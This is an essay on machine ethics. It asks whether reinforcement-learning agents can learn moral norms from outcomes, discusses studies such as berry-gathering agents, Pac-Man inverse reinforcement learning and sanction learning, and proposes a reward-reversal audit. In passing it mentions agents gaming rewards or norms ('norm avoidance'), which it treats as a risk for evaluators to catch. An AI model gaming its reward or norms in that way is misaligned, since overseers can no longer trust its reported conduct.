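# Whether artificial agents can derive ethical norms from outcomes, and how to test the claim

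## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to build artificial agents whose conduct is morally acceptable. In much of the early work, researchers wrote moral rules for the agents by hand. Other researchers leave out the rules, let agents learn from the outcomes of their actions, and report that the agents came to behave ethically.

In an invented example, several simulated agents live on a grid where berries grow. Each loses a little health at every step, regains some by eating, and dies when its health reaches zero. An agent can pick berries or take them from a neighbour, and nothing in its program forbids taking from a neighbour who has less. Early in training, the agent takes from whoever is closest. Thousands of rounds later, it has stopped taking from neighbours who have less, and its designer claims that it has derived an ethical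 norm from outcomes.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) describes an experiment with four agents and twelve berries on a grid. The agents could not steal berries, but they could throw them to one another, and they learned habits such as throwing a berry when their own health was high and a neighbour was doing badly. The paper describes these habits as learned ethical norms. The researchers did not program the throwing rule, but they did program a bonus for improving the position of the worst-off agent, so "learned from outcomes" needs a careful definition.

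### How an agent learns from outcomes

An agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment, and the environment is whatever it acts on, including other agents. An outcome is what follows an action. If an agent eats a berry, for example, the outcomes may be that the berry is gone, a neighbour is hungrier, and a third agent retaliates. In reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly observes the state of the environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. It learns a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

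An outcome is different from a reward. If an agent takes a berry from a starving neighbour, the neighbour's death is an outcome. Whether that death changes the agent's reward depends on the reward function, which the designer usually writes. If the reward is 1 for each berry eaten, wherever the berry came from, the neighbour's hunger can affect the agent's learning only indirectly, for instance if hungry neighbours fight back. Some designers use a moral reward, which is defined from an ethical theory, for example as the sum of all players' payoffs.

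Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, shows how little else is going on. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state s and an action a. The entry is its current estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that state. After each step it corrects the entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

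R is the reward the agent has just received, and s′ is the state it has reached. The term with "max" is the best value it currently expects from that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The bracket therefore measures how much better or worse the step went than the agent had expected, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves in response.

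For real numbers, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, are a good source. They had pairs of Q-learners play social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. In their Prisoner's Dilemma both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. The learning rate is 0.01, the discount factor is 0.90, and every table entry starts at 0. One of their agents, the Utilitarian, receives the sum of the two payoffs as its reward. Suppose both players cooperate on the first move. The reward is 3 + 3 = 6, and the entry for cooperating becomes

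$$0 + 0.01 \times [6 + 0.90 \times 0 - 0] = 0.06$$

If the two kept cooperating forever, the entry would rise gradually towards 60, where the bracket is zero because 6 + 0.90 × 60 = 60.

If the Utilitarian had defected against a cooperator on that first move, its reward would have been 4 + 1 = 5, and its entry for defecting would be 0.05, below the 0.06 for cooperating. A selfish agent, which counts only its own payoff, would get 0.03 for cooperating and 0.04 for defecting. Both agents use the same update rule, but their different rewards push the Utilitarian towards cooperation and the selfish agent towards defection.

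An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never learn how good the others are, so Q-learners sometimes act at random, usually less often as training goes on. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead. Woodgate and colleagues used such a network for their berry gatherers.

A language model can also serve as the agent. It takes a description of the situation and outputs its choice, and researchers can fine-tune it on rewards in much the same way. But it has already learned from a great deal of human moral discussion in its training text, so the claim that it was given no moral rules is much weaker than the same claim about an agent that starts as a table of zeros.

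### Ethical theories, and the agents built from them

Consequentialism judges an action by its consequences. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it conforms to a duty or norm, so breaking a promise can be wrong even where it would do slightly more good. Virtue ethics holds that a good agent acts from character traits such as fairness or care, which may conflict within one agent.

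Judging by consequences still leaves open which consequences matter. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, turned several answers into training signals for berry-gathering agents. Egoism seeks the best result for oneself, utilitarianism the largest total, maximin the best position for whoever is worst off, and egalitarianism equal shares. These principles all look only at outcomes, but they can disagree about which outcome is best. Suppose three agents could end up with 14, 5 and 3 berries, or with 8, 6 and 6, or with 5 each. A utilitarian picks the first option because it has the largest total (22 berries), and maximin picks the second because nobody has fewer than 6. An egalitarian picks the third because the shares are equal, even though only the poorest agent gains compared with the first option.

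An outcome-based agent learns or computes its choices from the consequences of actions. A rule-based agent has a rule that limits or scores its actions regardless of their consequences. Some researchers have used a rule as a filter, adding a supervisor program that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A rule can also determine the agent's reward. The Deontological agent that Tennant and colleagues built loses 5 points whenever it defects against an opponent who cooperated on the previous move, and otherwise receives nothing. It uses the same Q-learning update as their Utilitarian agent, but its reward doesn't depend on the payoffs.

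So knowing that an agent learned by reinforcement tells us little about what kind of agent it is. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that instilling ethics through rewards tends to align naturally with consequentialism, because the designer assigns numbers to the outcomes of actions. That holds when the numbers are assigned to outcomes, but a designer can just as well assign them to the acts themselves.

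Virtue ethics does not fit well into the division between outcome-based and rule-based agents. Tennant and colleagues scored one virtue, equality, by how evenly payoffs were divided, and another, kindness, by giving a fixed 5 points for cooperating. In the terms used here, the equality agent is outcome-based and the kindness agent is rule-based. Both scores leave out most of what virtue ethicists say about character, and the researchers call their agents very simplified forms of ethical systems.

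### Top-down and bottom-up

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen drew an older distinction, between top-down and bottom-up machine ethics, in *Moral Machines* (2009) and earlier work. A top-down designer builds the agent to obey a moral theory or a set of rules, while a bottom-up designer states no principle in advance and lets the agent learn how to behave from experience.

Top-down and bottom-up approaches both have well-known problems. The standard top-down example is Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human, but nobody has managed to define "harm" for every situation a robot might meet. Rules can also conflict. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot freezes because moving either way would bring it closer to breaking one law or another, and its human colleagues end up in danger. Bottom-up learning avoids the need to write rules but doesn't guarantee what the agent will learn.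 *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses three social dilemmas that play out over many moves, including Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if the agents leave some uneaten. The paper notes that agents trained independently, each on its own reward alone, fail to cooperate in these games. The usual remedy is to add a term to each agent's objective for how the others are doing, which is itself top-down design.

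Wallach and Allen recommended mixing the two approaches. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, place them on a continuum. Hard-coded logical rules are at one end, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is at the other. This method trains a language model on people's rankings of its answers without stating what makes an answer good. Moral rewards fall in between, since the designer states the principle and the agent works out how to act on it. The berry throwers of Woodgate and colleagues belong in the middle, as does any agent in the invented harvest world whose designer included a concern for the poor in the reward.

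The two distinctions are independent. A designer can impose an outcome standard from the top down, for example by giving agents a bonus for helping the worst-off, and an agent can learn a rule from the bottom up by copying neighbours who never take from the poor.

### Four claims in one

"The agent derived an ethical norm" packs together several statements, and the evidence for one may do nothing for the next. In rising order of strength:

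1. The behaviour claim: the agent behaves acceptably in the conditions where researchers tested it.
2. The persistence claim: the behaviour continues in new conditions.
3. The norm claim: the agent treats the behaviour as a norm, complying when compliance costs it something and enforcing it on others.
4. The justification claim: the norm is morally justified.

Testing the behaviour claim requires measurements and a comparison group. Behavioural metrics record what agents did or what resulted, such as the cooperation rate, the total payoff or how long the agents survived. Normative metrics score conduct against a stated moral standard, such as the number of times an agent took from a poorer neighbour. A drop in thefts means little unless researchers compare the agents with a group trained under a different reward and check that the poorer neighbours still had berries to take. Training runs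 should also be repeated, because chance strongly affects the results; Tennant and colleagues ran each pairing in their games 100 times. In *Hybrid Approaches*, the same researchers add that an evaluation should measure things the reward did not encode, because an agent can collect a high reward in ways the designer never intended. None of this requires a view about the agent's inner life. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) uses a definition under which a moral agent is any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil, which a very crude program can meet.

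To test the persistence claim, researchers should use a transfer test, which changes the conditions in a way chosen to distinguish a norm from a habit. Learned behavior may not carry over to new conditions. A Q-learner with a table has no preference in a state it never visited, because every entry there still holds its starting value. A neural network produces some answer for any state, but not necessarily the hoped-for one. Language models can also behave differently when conditions change. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language-model agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma and in a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Every model cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents' morality scores also shifted with the moral framing of the story and with whether their survival was at stake. Part of the gap between the games may come from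 the scoring, since the pot allows partial contributions and the Prisoner's Dilemma does not. Even so, a good score in one game was a poor predictor of the score in the other.

The norm claim depends heavily on what "norm" means. Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents share it, a threshold they take from earlier literature. This is a reasonable measure of convergence, but it would make "eat when hungry" a norm. This report uses a stricter definition, in which a norm is a standard of conduct that agents comply with and enforce, whether or not it is morally right. Agents enforce norms through sanctions, which are rewards or punishments that one agent gives another for its conduct. Woodgate and colleagues use "sanction" differently, for points that an agent's own ethics module adds to or subtracts from its reward without any other agent noticing.

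A researcher who wants to show that an agent follows a norm at a cost has to measure the cost in something other than reward, such as the agent's own health or berries. Training pushes a reinforcement learner towards whatever brings the most expected reward, so it makes little sense to ask whether it will knowingly give up reward for a norm. In the berry world, a Rawlsian agent earns 0.8 points for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one, but it also gains 0.4 if the throw helps the worst-off agent and loses 0.4 if it passes up the chance to help. When it has that chance, throwing earns 0.9 in total and eating earns 0.4, so the agent gives up no reward by throwing.

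Evidence of enforcement needs similar care. In Commons Harvest, agents can fire a beam at one another, and Mohamed and colleagues point out that an agent averse to having less than others has a reason to fire at those who take more. Such an agent punishes the rich, whether or not they took from the poor. The firing would be evidence of a norm against taking from the poor only if agents targeted those who did so and spared those who got rich by picking their own berries.

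The justification claim needs moral argument, which simulations cannot replace, however many are run. Agents in a harvest world could converge on leaving all the fruit to the tallest, go hungry to comply, and punish anyone who shared with the short. The first three claims would then be true, but the norm would still be bad. Knoks and Slavkovik insist that words like "ethical", when applied to an AI agent, must refer to definite moral categories. Some of these concern whether an act is right, others whether a state of affairs is good, and others whether the agent responded to the situation for the right reasons. Someone who donates to a medical charity only to look good has done the right thing without "getting things right", as the philosophers Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way put it. An agent that leaves its neighbour's berries alone because of a penalty may be in a similar position.

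There is also no settled moral theory to check the norm against. Woodgate and colleagues borrow their justification from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society with unequal shares should give priority to those who have least. Their simulation shows what happens when agents receive a reward modelled on that principle. They rely on Rawls for the claim that the principle is correct, so a critic who rejects it can still accept every number in the paper. Results can inform the moral argument, for instance by showing that a norm against taking from the poor keeps more agents alive. But if Hume was right that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone, the premise that their survival matters has to come from somewhere else.

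## Finding where the values came from

When a trained agent behaves well, its training has usually included some premise about what is good, and an auditor can often find out where it entered. The auditor first lists everything the researchers fixed before training began: the reward, the available actions, the features the learner could observe, any examples it learned from, and any reactions built into the other agents. For each item, the auditor asks whether someone with different moral views would have set it differently. If so, the researchers supplied moral content there. The agent learned whatever it worked out beyond the list.

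Limits on what an agent can do are easy to overlook. The berry-throwing agents in Woodgate and colleagues' study could not steal, so never stealing is no evidence that they learned not to. A reward that the designer wrote from a named ethical theory, as Tennant and colleagues did for their game-playing agents, is much easier to spot. The harder cases are studies where agents receive moral content indirectly, through a utility function they have to discover, examples of good play, a ranking of values, or punishment by other agents.

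### A hidden moral utility

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, criticise rule-based systems because their designers must write down every ethical rule in advance. They present their own method as removing that requirement. Their agent assumes that there is one "true" ethical utility function and gathers evidence about which function it is. Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the current state, in this case what morality requires.

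They test the idea on "Cake or Death", a toy problem from Stuart Armstrong. The agent is unsure whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and gives each possibility even odds. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion, who always gives the correct answer. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. Asking earns nothing, and neither does the wrong act. The expected values are:

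$$\text{bake at once: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

$$\text{kill at once: } 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$$

$$\text{ask, then act on the answer: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$$

So the best policy is to ask the companion. Abel and colleagues call this sensible, and it is a sensible way to handle uncertainty. But the agent learns only the companion's answer. The designers supplied the two candidate moralities, the probability of each, the scores and the companion's reliability. If the companion answers that killing is ethical, the agent kills three people, which is optimal by the standard it was built to meet.

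The scores also contain a moral judgement, because killing three people wrongly scores zero, the same as baking a cake that nobody was morally owed. As a result, if there is no companion to ask, killing at once is the best policy, and the agent would have to be more than 75% sure that baking was the ethical option before it baked. If the designers had set wrongful killing at −100, the expected score for killing at once would be 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 100 = −48.5. The agent could not learn which number to use from anything it could observe in this problem.

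In their second test, a person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. The penalty for losing the robot is 20 points if the person values it more than the object and 5 points if not, while the penalty for asking is half a point. When there is a fire, the best policy is to ask first. This is a more useful kind of learning, since the robot finds out what a particular person wants. The designers still decided that the robot should act on that person's wishes. Abel and colleagues leave open who should teach such agents and what to do when teachers disagree. They also expect later systems to replace the "ask" action with methods such as learning from demonstrations.

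### Demonstrations of good behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes examples of how someone acts and searches for a reward function under which acting that way would be best. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues used it in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019) to teach a Pac-Man agent not to eat ghosts without giving it the rule.

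In this version of the game, Pac-Man earns points by eating dots and loses if he touches a ghost. For a short time after swallowing a power pellet, however, he can eat ghosts for 200 points each. Sparing them lowers the maximum score on this maze from about 2170 points to 1370.

The algorithm used 100 example games to assign a weight to each of four events. The researchers ran it twice, once on games by an agent that played purely for points and once on games by an agent that avoided eating ghosts.

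| Event | Reward in the game | Weight learned from play for points | Weight learned from ghost-sparing play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +0.00244 | +0.00284 |
| Winning | +500 | +0.13880 | +0.05507 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +0.28249 | −0.97059 |
| Losing to a ghost | −500 | −0.94917 | −0.23434 |

The original is a more reliable source for these figures than Knoks and Slavkovik's later account, which contains two errors. The later account lists the reward for losing to a ghost before the reward for eating one but keeps the learned weights in their original order, so −0.97059 seems to belong to losing, although the discussion correctly attributes it to eating ghosts. It also prints the weight for winning as 0.5507, which is ten times too large.

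The method recovered the prohibition well. An agent trained on the ghost-sparing weights, which were learned from 100 games, ate 0.03 ghosts per game on average and scored 1268.52, against 1675.86 for the agent that played for points. But the prohibition originated in a reward function that Noothigattu and colleagues had written themselves. They would have preferred human demonstrators, but for simplicity they generated the games with a program. They trained that program on the normal game plus a penalty of 1000 points for eating a ghost, then had it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error.

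The researchers also chose the four events. If they had left "eating a ghost" off the list, the learner could not have represented the rule directly, however many examples it saw.

At each step, a component of the final agent called the orchestrator picks between two policies, one that plays for points and one that spares ghosts. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the orchestrator's training gives to the ghost-sparing reward. When λ was at most 0.215, the agent ate many ghosts, and when it was above 0.22, it ate almost none. The user sets λ, and a longer account of the same work, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018), leaves learning λ from demonstrations to future work.

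The agent did learn something that nobody had demonstrated or programmed. At moderate settings above the threshold, it played for points while no ghost was edible and switched to the ghost-sparing policy as soon as one was. Even here it had some help, because the orchestrator received only one fact about the game, the distance to the nearest edible ghost.

If humans had supplied the demonstrations, the agent would have learned its values from them, along with their bad habits. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) make this objection to learning ethics by observation in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They add that the agent learns no explicit norm that anyone could inspect. This matters when a norm allows no exceptions, such as a rule that a shopping robot must never steal.

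### Ranked rewards, and what the guarantee assumes

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead state the moral standard openly and translate it into rewards. They define a moral value as a set of norms, which oblige, permit or prohibit actions, together with a function that scores how praiseworthy each action is, from −1 to 1. They include the function because some acts, such as charity, are good without being obligatory. The normative reward, R_N, subtracts 1 point for each norm the agent violates. The evaluative reward, R_E, adds the score of any praiseworthy act. Acts that are blameworthy but permitted receive an R_E of zero.

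The agent also has an ordinary goal, with its own reward R₀. During training it receives a single number that combines the two:

$$R = R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E)$$

The designer has to make the ethical weight w_e large enough that no gain on the ordinary goal can outweigh ethical conduct. In the "public civility game", for example, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking the path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent gets 20 points when it reaches its destination and loses 1 point for each step before that. A norm prohibits hitting the other agent, and putting the garbage in the bin earns the full 1 point of praise.

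Three policies are each best for some range of weights. The values below are the agent's expected total future rewards, with later rewards discounted.

| Policy | Ordinary goal | Ethical reward | Best when w_e is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below about 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between about 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

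Comparing the bottom two rows gives the last threshold. The Ethical policy scores higher when 0.59 + 0.24w_e is greater than 1.43 + 0.12w_e, so w_e must exceed 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. The researchers chose 7.1, and a Q-learner converged on the Ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. One line of the paper misprints the weight as 0.71, at which the Unethical policy would be best, so replications should use 7.1.

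Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that their algorithm can always find such a weight. Under the reward it returns, every optimal policy is ethical by the chosen standard and does as well on the ordinary goal as any ethical policy can. The proof, and the claim that an agent will actually learn such a policy, rest on these assumptions:

- The environment is finite.
- The norms do not contradict one another, so there are no genuine moral dilemmas.
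- At least one policy violates no norm and also earns the most praise possible.
- The agent's learning algorithm finds an optimal policy. Q-learning with a table does so given enough exploration and training, but a neural network comes with no such assurance.

The guarantee holds whether or not the chosen value is good. The researchers separate the ethical problem of deciding which moral theory to encode from the technical problem of encoding it, and address only the second. Since their theorem covers any value that meets its conditions, it would also cover "incivility", under which using the bin is prohibited and hitting people with garbage is praiseworthy. The designers supplied the entire standard, and the agent learned how to meet it while still getting to work. The agent is also rule-based, because its ethical reward is attached to acts such as putting garbage in the bin.

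Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) later extended the approach to several values at once in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. They trained a simulated autonomous vehicle on safety, comfort and "achievement", meaning the agent's own objective. The designer ranks the values lexicographically, so even a tiny gain on the first priority is better than a large gain on the second (*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, 2025). The vehicle's learned behaviour changed with the ranking, so the ranking is moral content and belongs on the auditor's list.

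### Sanctions from other agents

Sanctions look like a better case for learning norms from outcomes. When one agent punishes another for an act, the punishment is a real outcome of that act, and no theorist has to score the act in advance. Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers show how much designers may still have to supply.

*Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies reinforcement learners in a world with several kinds of berries, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so the agents struggled to work out which berry had harmed them. One version of the world had no rules. In another, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. Any agent that ate it got a mark visible to the others, who earned reward by punishing marked agents. A third version added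 a taboo on a harmless berry.

The agents avoided the poison better when it was taboo, because punishment came sooner than illness. More surprisingly, they did better still when a second, pointless taboo was added. It gave them more practice at punishing, and they learned to comply only once others were reliably enforcing the rules. The agents therefore learned both to enforce and to obey, as the stricter definition of a norm requires. But the researchers had chosen which berries were taboo, programmed the mark and rewarded the agents for punishing. The agents enforced the pointless rule along with the useful one, and they had no way to tell that only one of them prevented harm.

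In *A Learning Agent That Acquires Social Norms from Public Sanctions* (2023), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues did not specify which behaviour the agents should punish. Each agent could observe every punishment in the group, and it trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The agent then received extra reward for punishing in line with that prediction. Over time, the agents developed shared patterns of punishment.

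This comes much closer to a norm that the agents produced themselves. The designers gave them a motive to punish whatever the group punishes, but the group's own history determined what that was. If agents copy past punishments, a pattern that becomes common early can reinforce itself whether or not it helps anyone, so the researchers investigated when the resulting norms benefit the group and when they don't.

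### When a learner's behaviour counts as moral

Knowing who supplied a standard doesn't settle whether conduct that meets it is moral. Knoks and Slavkovik propose criteria for reinforcement learners, beginning with self-interest because textbooks often describe a learner as if the reward were its own good. By that standard, an action is good for the agent if its reward is positive, and right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward overall. An action with a negative reward can therefore be right if it leads to a large enough gain later.

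On their account, morality is a separate standard with a similar structure. What is best for the agent may be morally bad, so the designer needs a distinct reward function to represent morality. Behaviour is moral if it belongs to a policy that is best by that function. They also want the function to have several parts, because a single number cannot represent an act as good in one respect and bad in another. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child does the right thing overall, but the promise was still a reason to go, which helps explain why the rescuer feels a need to apologise.

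Knoks and Slavkovik apply these criteria to three of the approaches above. The Cake or Death agent has a "true" ethical utility function, so moral terms at least apply to it. But by that function, killing three people is the morally best act in one of the two possible worlds. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the agent finds only one of the morally optimal policies. In a world where baking is right, baking at once is just as good as asking first. They add that the agent is moral only incidentally, because it picks its policy by expected reward. Another weakness is that the agent has no goal except acting morally.

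The Pac-Man agent does have another goal, but it receives the harshest criticism. Its learned weights combine points for eating dots and winning with a penalty for eating ghosts, so no function represents morality alone. The paper concludes that "there is no basis for classifying behavior as moral" in this case.

They think the ranked values in the 2026 paper fit their account much better, because each value has its own reward function. But they object to the fixed ranking. Saving a life matters more than keeping a promise in the drowning case, but the order of the two might be reversed in other situations. They also doubt that achievement is a moral value. If it ranks above a real moral value, the agent will sometimes learn to put its own goal ahead of morality. The 2022 construction avoids this problem because it keeps the ordinary goal outside the ethical reward and always ranks it second.

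The demand for a separate moral reward function seems too strong. Judging conduct requires a moral standard, but the standard doesn't have to be part of the agent's training. We judge people's conduct without first identifying a moral reward function in them. If eating ghosts is wrong, an agent that eats an average of 0.03 ghosts per game almost always complies, and anyone can check this by counting. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves describe the field of normative multi-agent systems, where researchers stipulate that certain norms are moral and call behaviour moral insofar as it complies with them. They accept that this gives clear criteria, but doubt that it reflects how philosophers understand morality.

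The demand also treats very similar cases differently. The agent in the civility game and the ghost-sparing agent both train on one blended number. The civility agent's moral component is separate only in the designers' specification, but the program that generated the Pac-Man demonstrations was also trained with a separately specified moral component, the 1000-point penalty. A separate function is also no safeguard, since the one that awards 3 points for killing three people passes this part of the test.

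A defender could reply that separate functions make conduct easier to explain. If real people had supplied the Pac-Man games, no one could tell from a weight of −0.97 whether they thought eating ghosts was wrong or just too risky. This is a good reason to keep moral and ordinary rewards apart where possible, but it doesn't follow that moral terms cannot apply to an agent whose rewards are mixed. Knoks and Slavkovik say that their criterion should not be decisive on its own.

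### Reversing the moral content

An auditor can test where a norm came from by reversing the suspected moral content and training the agents again. Suppose the designer of the invented harvest world had penalised taking from poorer neighbours. The auditor would penalise taking from richer neighbours instead and keep everything else the same, including the map, the learning algorithm and the amount of training. If the agents then learn to take from poorer neighbours as readily as they had learned to spare them, the content of the norm came from the designer. If other agents enforce the norm, the auditor reverses the rule they enforce, and the same result would show that the content came from those agents.

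The Pac-Man study contains something close to this check. The same algorithm, given the same four events and the same number of games, learned a value of +0.28249 for eating a ghost from one demonstrator's examples and −0.97059 from the other's. The sign of the learned value changed with the demonstrator, although the demonstrators' rewards weren't exact opposites. One was trained on the game's ordinary 200-point bonus, and the other had an extra penalty of 1000. In Cake or Death, changing the companion's answer produces the reversal without retraining.

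Reversing a reward by changing a penalty into a bonus can lead the agent to repeat the act endlessly to collect points, which is a different task from following the opposite norm. It is usually better to keep the penalty and change which act triggers it. The auditor should then score the agents' conduct rather than their reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms much as other agents game their rewards. Each version also needs many training runs, with a record of how many produced the norm and how long they took.

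A third version, with no moral reward or sanctioned rule, makes the results easier to interpret. If the norm appears there too, something in the environment supports it. In the civility game, the ordinary outcomes favour incivility, because the best policy with an ethical weight of zero is to throw the garbage regardless. The moral reward has to overcome those outcomes, so an agent would probably learn the reversed norm more easily than the original.

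If the reversed norm is harder to learn, the auditor still has to find out why. One norm may just require more skill. Chasing ghosts, for example, is harder than leaving them alone. With a language model, values acquired from its training text may make the change harder. Or the outcomes may favour one norm. In the berry world of Köster and colleagues, a full reversal would make the nourishing berries taboo and allow agents to eat the poisonous ones. Obeying that rule would make the agents ill, so they might learn it more slowly or abandon it. The difference between how readily they learned and kept this rule and the original would measure how much the outcomes contributed, although the researchers also decided which berries were poisonous.

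## Whether outcomes alone can support a moral conclusion

The is-ought gap comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complains that writers on morality start with ordinary statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then switch without explanation to "ought" and "ought not". "Ought" adds something new, and he cannot see how anyone could deduce it from statements that lack it. Shortly before this passage, he discusses a deliberate murder. He says that however closely we examine it, we find only motives, feelings, thoughts and actions, and that we find the wrongness only when we notice our own disapproval.

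Simulations have the same limitation. In the invented harvest world, a record of who died supports a norm against taking from the poor only if deaths are bad. Someone who thought the grid was overcrowded could use the same record to argue for taking more from the poor.

Applied to artificial agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that learns from outcomes has only facts as evidence.
2. No moral conclusion follows from facts alone.
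3. A justified moral conclusion therefore needs a moral premise as well.
4. Experience did not give the agent that premise.

If all of this is right, outcomes alone cannot justify the agent's norm, however well the agent behaves.

Boyles (2024), in *Can’t Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, defends a version of this argument. He claims that bottom-up agents learn about ethics by collecting data from their surroundings, and that because these data are all factual, the agents' apparent moral judgements have no proper basis. An agent that picks up the customs of those around it has learned what they do but not what anyone ought to do. If it came across Confucian ethics, utilitarianism and care ethics, it would still have no reason to prefer one of them.

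Boyles had already made the same objection to autonomous weapons and to top-down agents. A top-down agent typically has a model of the world, which contains facts, and a utility function, which ranks possible states. In his view, nothing in the model can justify the ranking. By this argument, designers who write the rules by hand also need a moral premise, although theirs is easier to see.

### Combining principles with observation

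Value alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) argues that this requires ethical principles as well as data. It quotes the philosopher Daniel Singer's careful statement of the gap between facts and norms: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion". The word "relevantly" excludes logical tricks. For example, we can validly deduce "either it is raining or theft is wrong" from "it is raining", but the deduction doesn't show whether theft is wrong.

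Kim and colleagues argue that facts alone can't justify the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what. Adopting this premise would let us draw moral conclusions from observations of human behaviour, but the premise itself needs a defence. It also looks doubtful in practice. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it soon began sending similar messages. Using data only from "unbiased" people would not solve the problem, because psychologists have found unconscious bias even in the moral judgements of professional ethicists.

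They propose that ethical theory should supply the principles and observation the facts needed to apply them. One principle, generalisation, requires that an agent's reasons for acting be consistent with everyone acting the same way for the same reasons. Suppose someone plans to steal a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone stole whenever these reasons applied, shops would tighten security and the thief could no longer expect to get away with it, so the plan fails the test. The principle comes from moral philosophy, but how shops would react is a factual question that researchers could put to shop owners.

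A harvest simulation could serve a similar purpose. Suppose an agent plans to take a poorer neighbour's berries because it wants them and can get away with it. Researchers could have every agent follow this plan. If the neighbours learn to guard their berries, the plan fails. If the poor are too weak to guard anything, the plan may well pass, and the objection to it would have to come from another of the paper's principles, respect for autonomy, which forbids interfering with other agents' ethical plans without their consent. Researchers can use the simulation to find out whether a plan passes a test, but not to decide which tests an action has to pass.

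Kim and colleagues leave the defence of their principles to other work. They draw on the Kantian view that such principles follow from what it means to act for a reason. If that view is right, the missing moral premise comes from reasoning about action rather than from experience. But many philosophers reject it, so the paper's argument that some principles are needed is stronger than its argument for these particular ones.

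### Reward as evidence about values

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, suggest how an agent's evidence may bear on values as well as facts. They think the human brain treats its reward signals as evidence about what the person values, and revises its beliefs about those values much as it revises any other belief.

For example, someone tries a new dish, enjoys it, and concludes that it is good. Then they learn that it is made of ant larvae, feel disgusted, and think less of it. Later they reflect that people have a built-in aversion to eating insects, which would explain the disgust regardless of what they really valued. They give the disgust less weight, as they would a reading from a faulty instrument, and partly return to their original opinion.

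The title refers to what such beliefs are about. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can still learn about him, because the books consistently describe the same boy. Wentworth and Lorell say that a person's values are real in a similar sense, to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly explains the person's rewards. They accept that this might be false of human beings. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz also argues, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, that identifying our values with reward, or with the expected value of actions, is incomplete.

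Suppose they are right, and an agent can learn from reward what it values. We can see how far this gets us by returning to the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used. Their Q-learners had no beliefs about their own values, but imagine two agents that could reason about the rewards they had received:

| What the agent and its opponent did | Reward of a selfish agent | Reward of the Utilitarian |
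|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 6 |
| The agent defected alone | 4 | 5 |
| The agent cooperated alone | 1 | 5 |
| Both defected | 2 | 4 |

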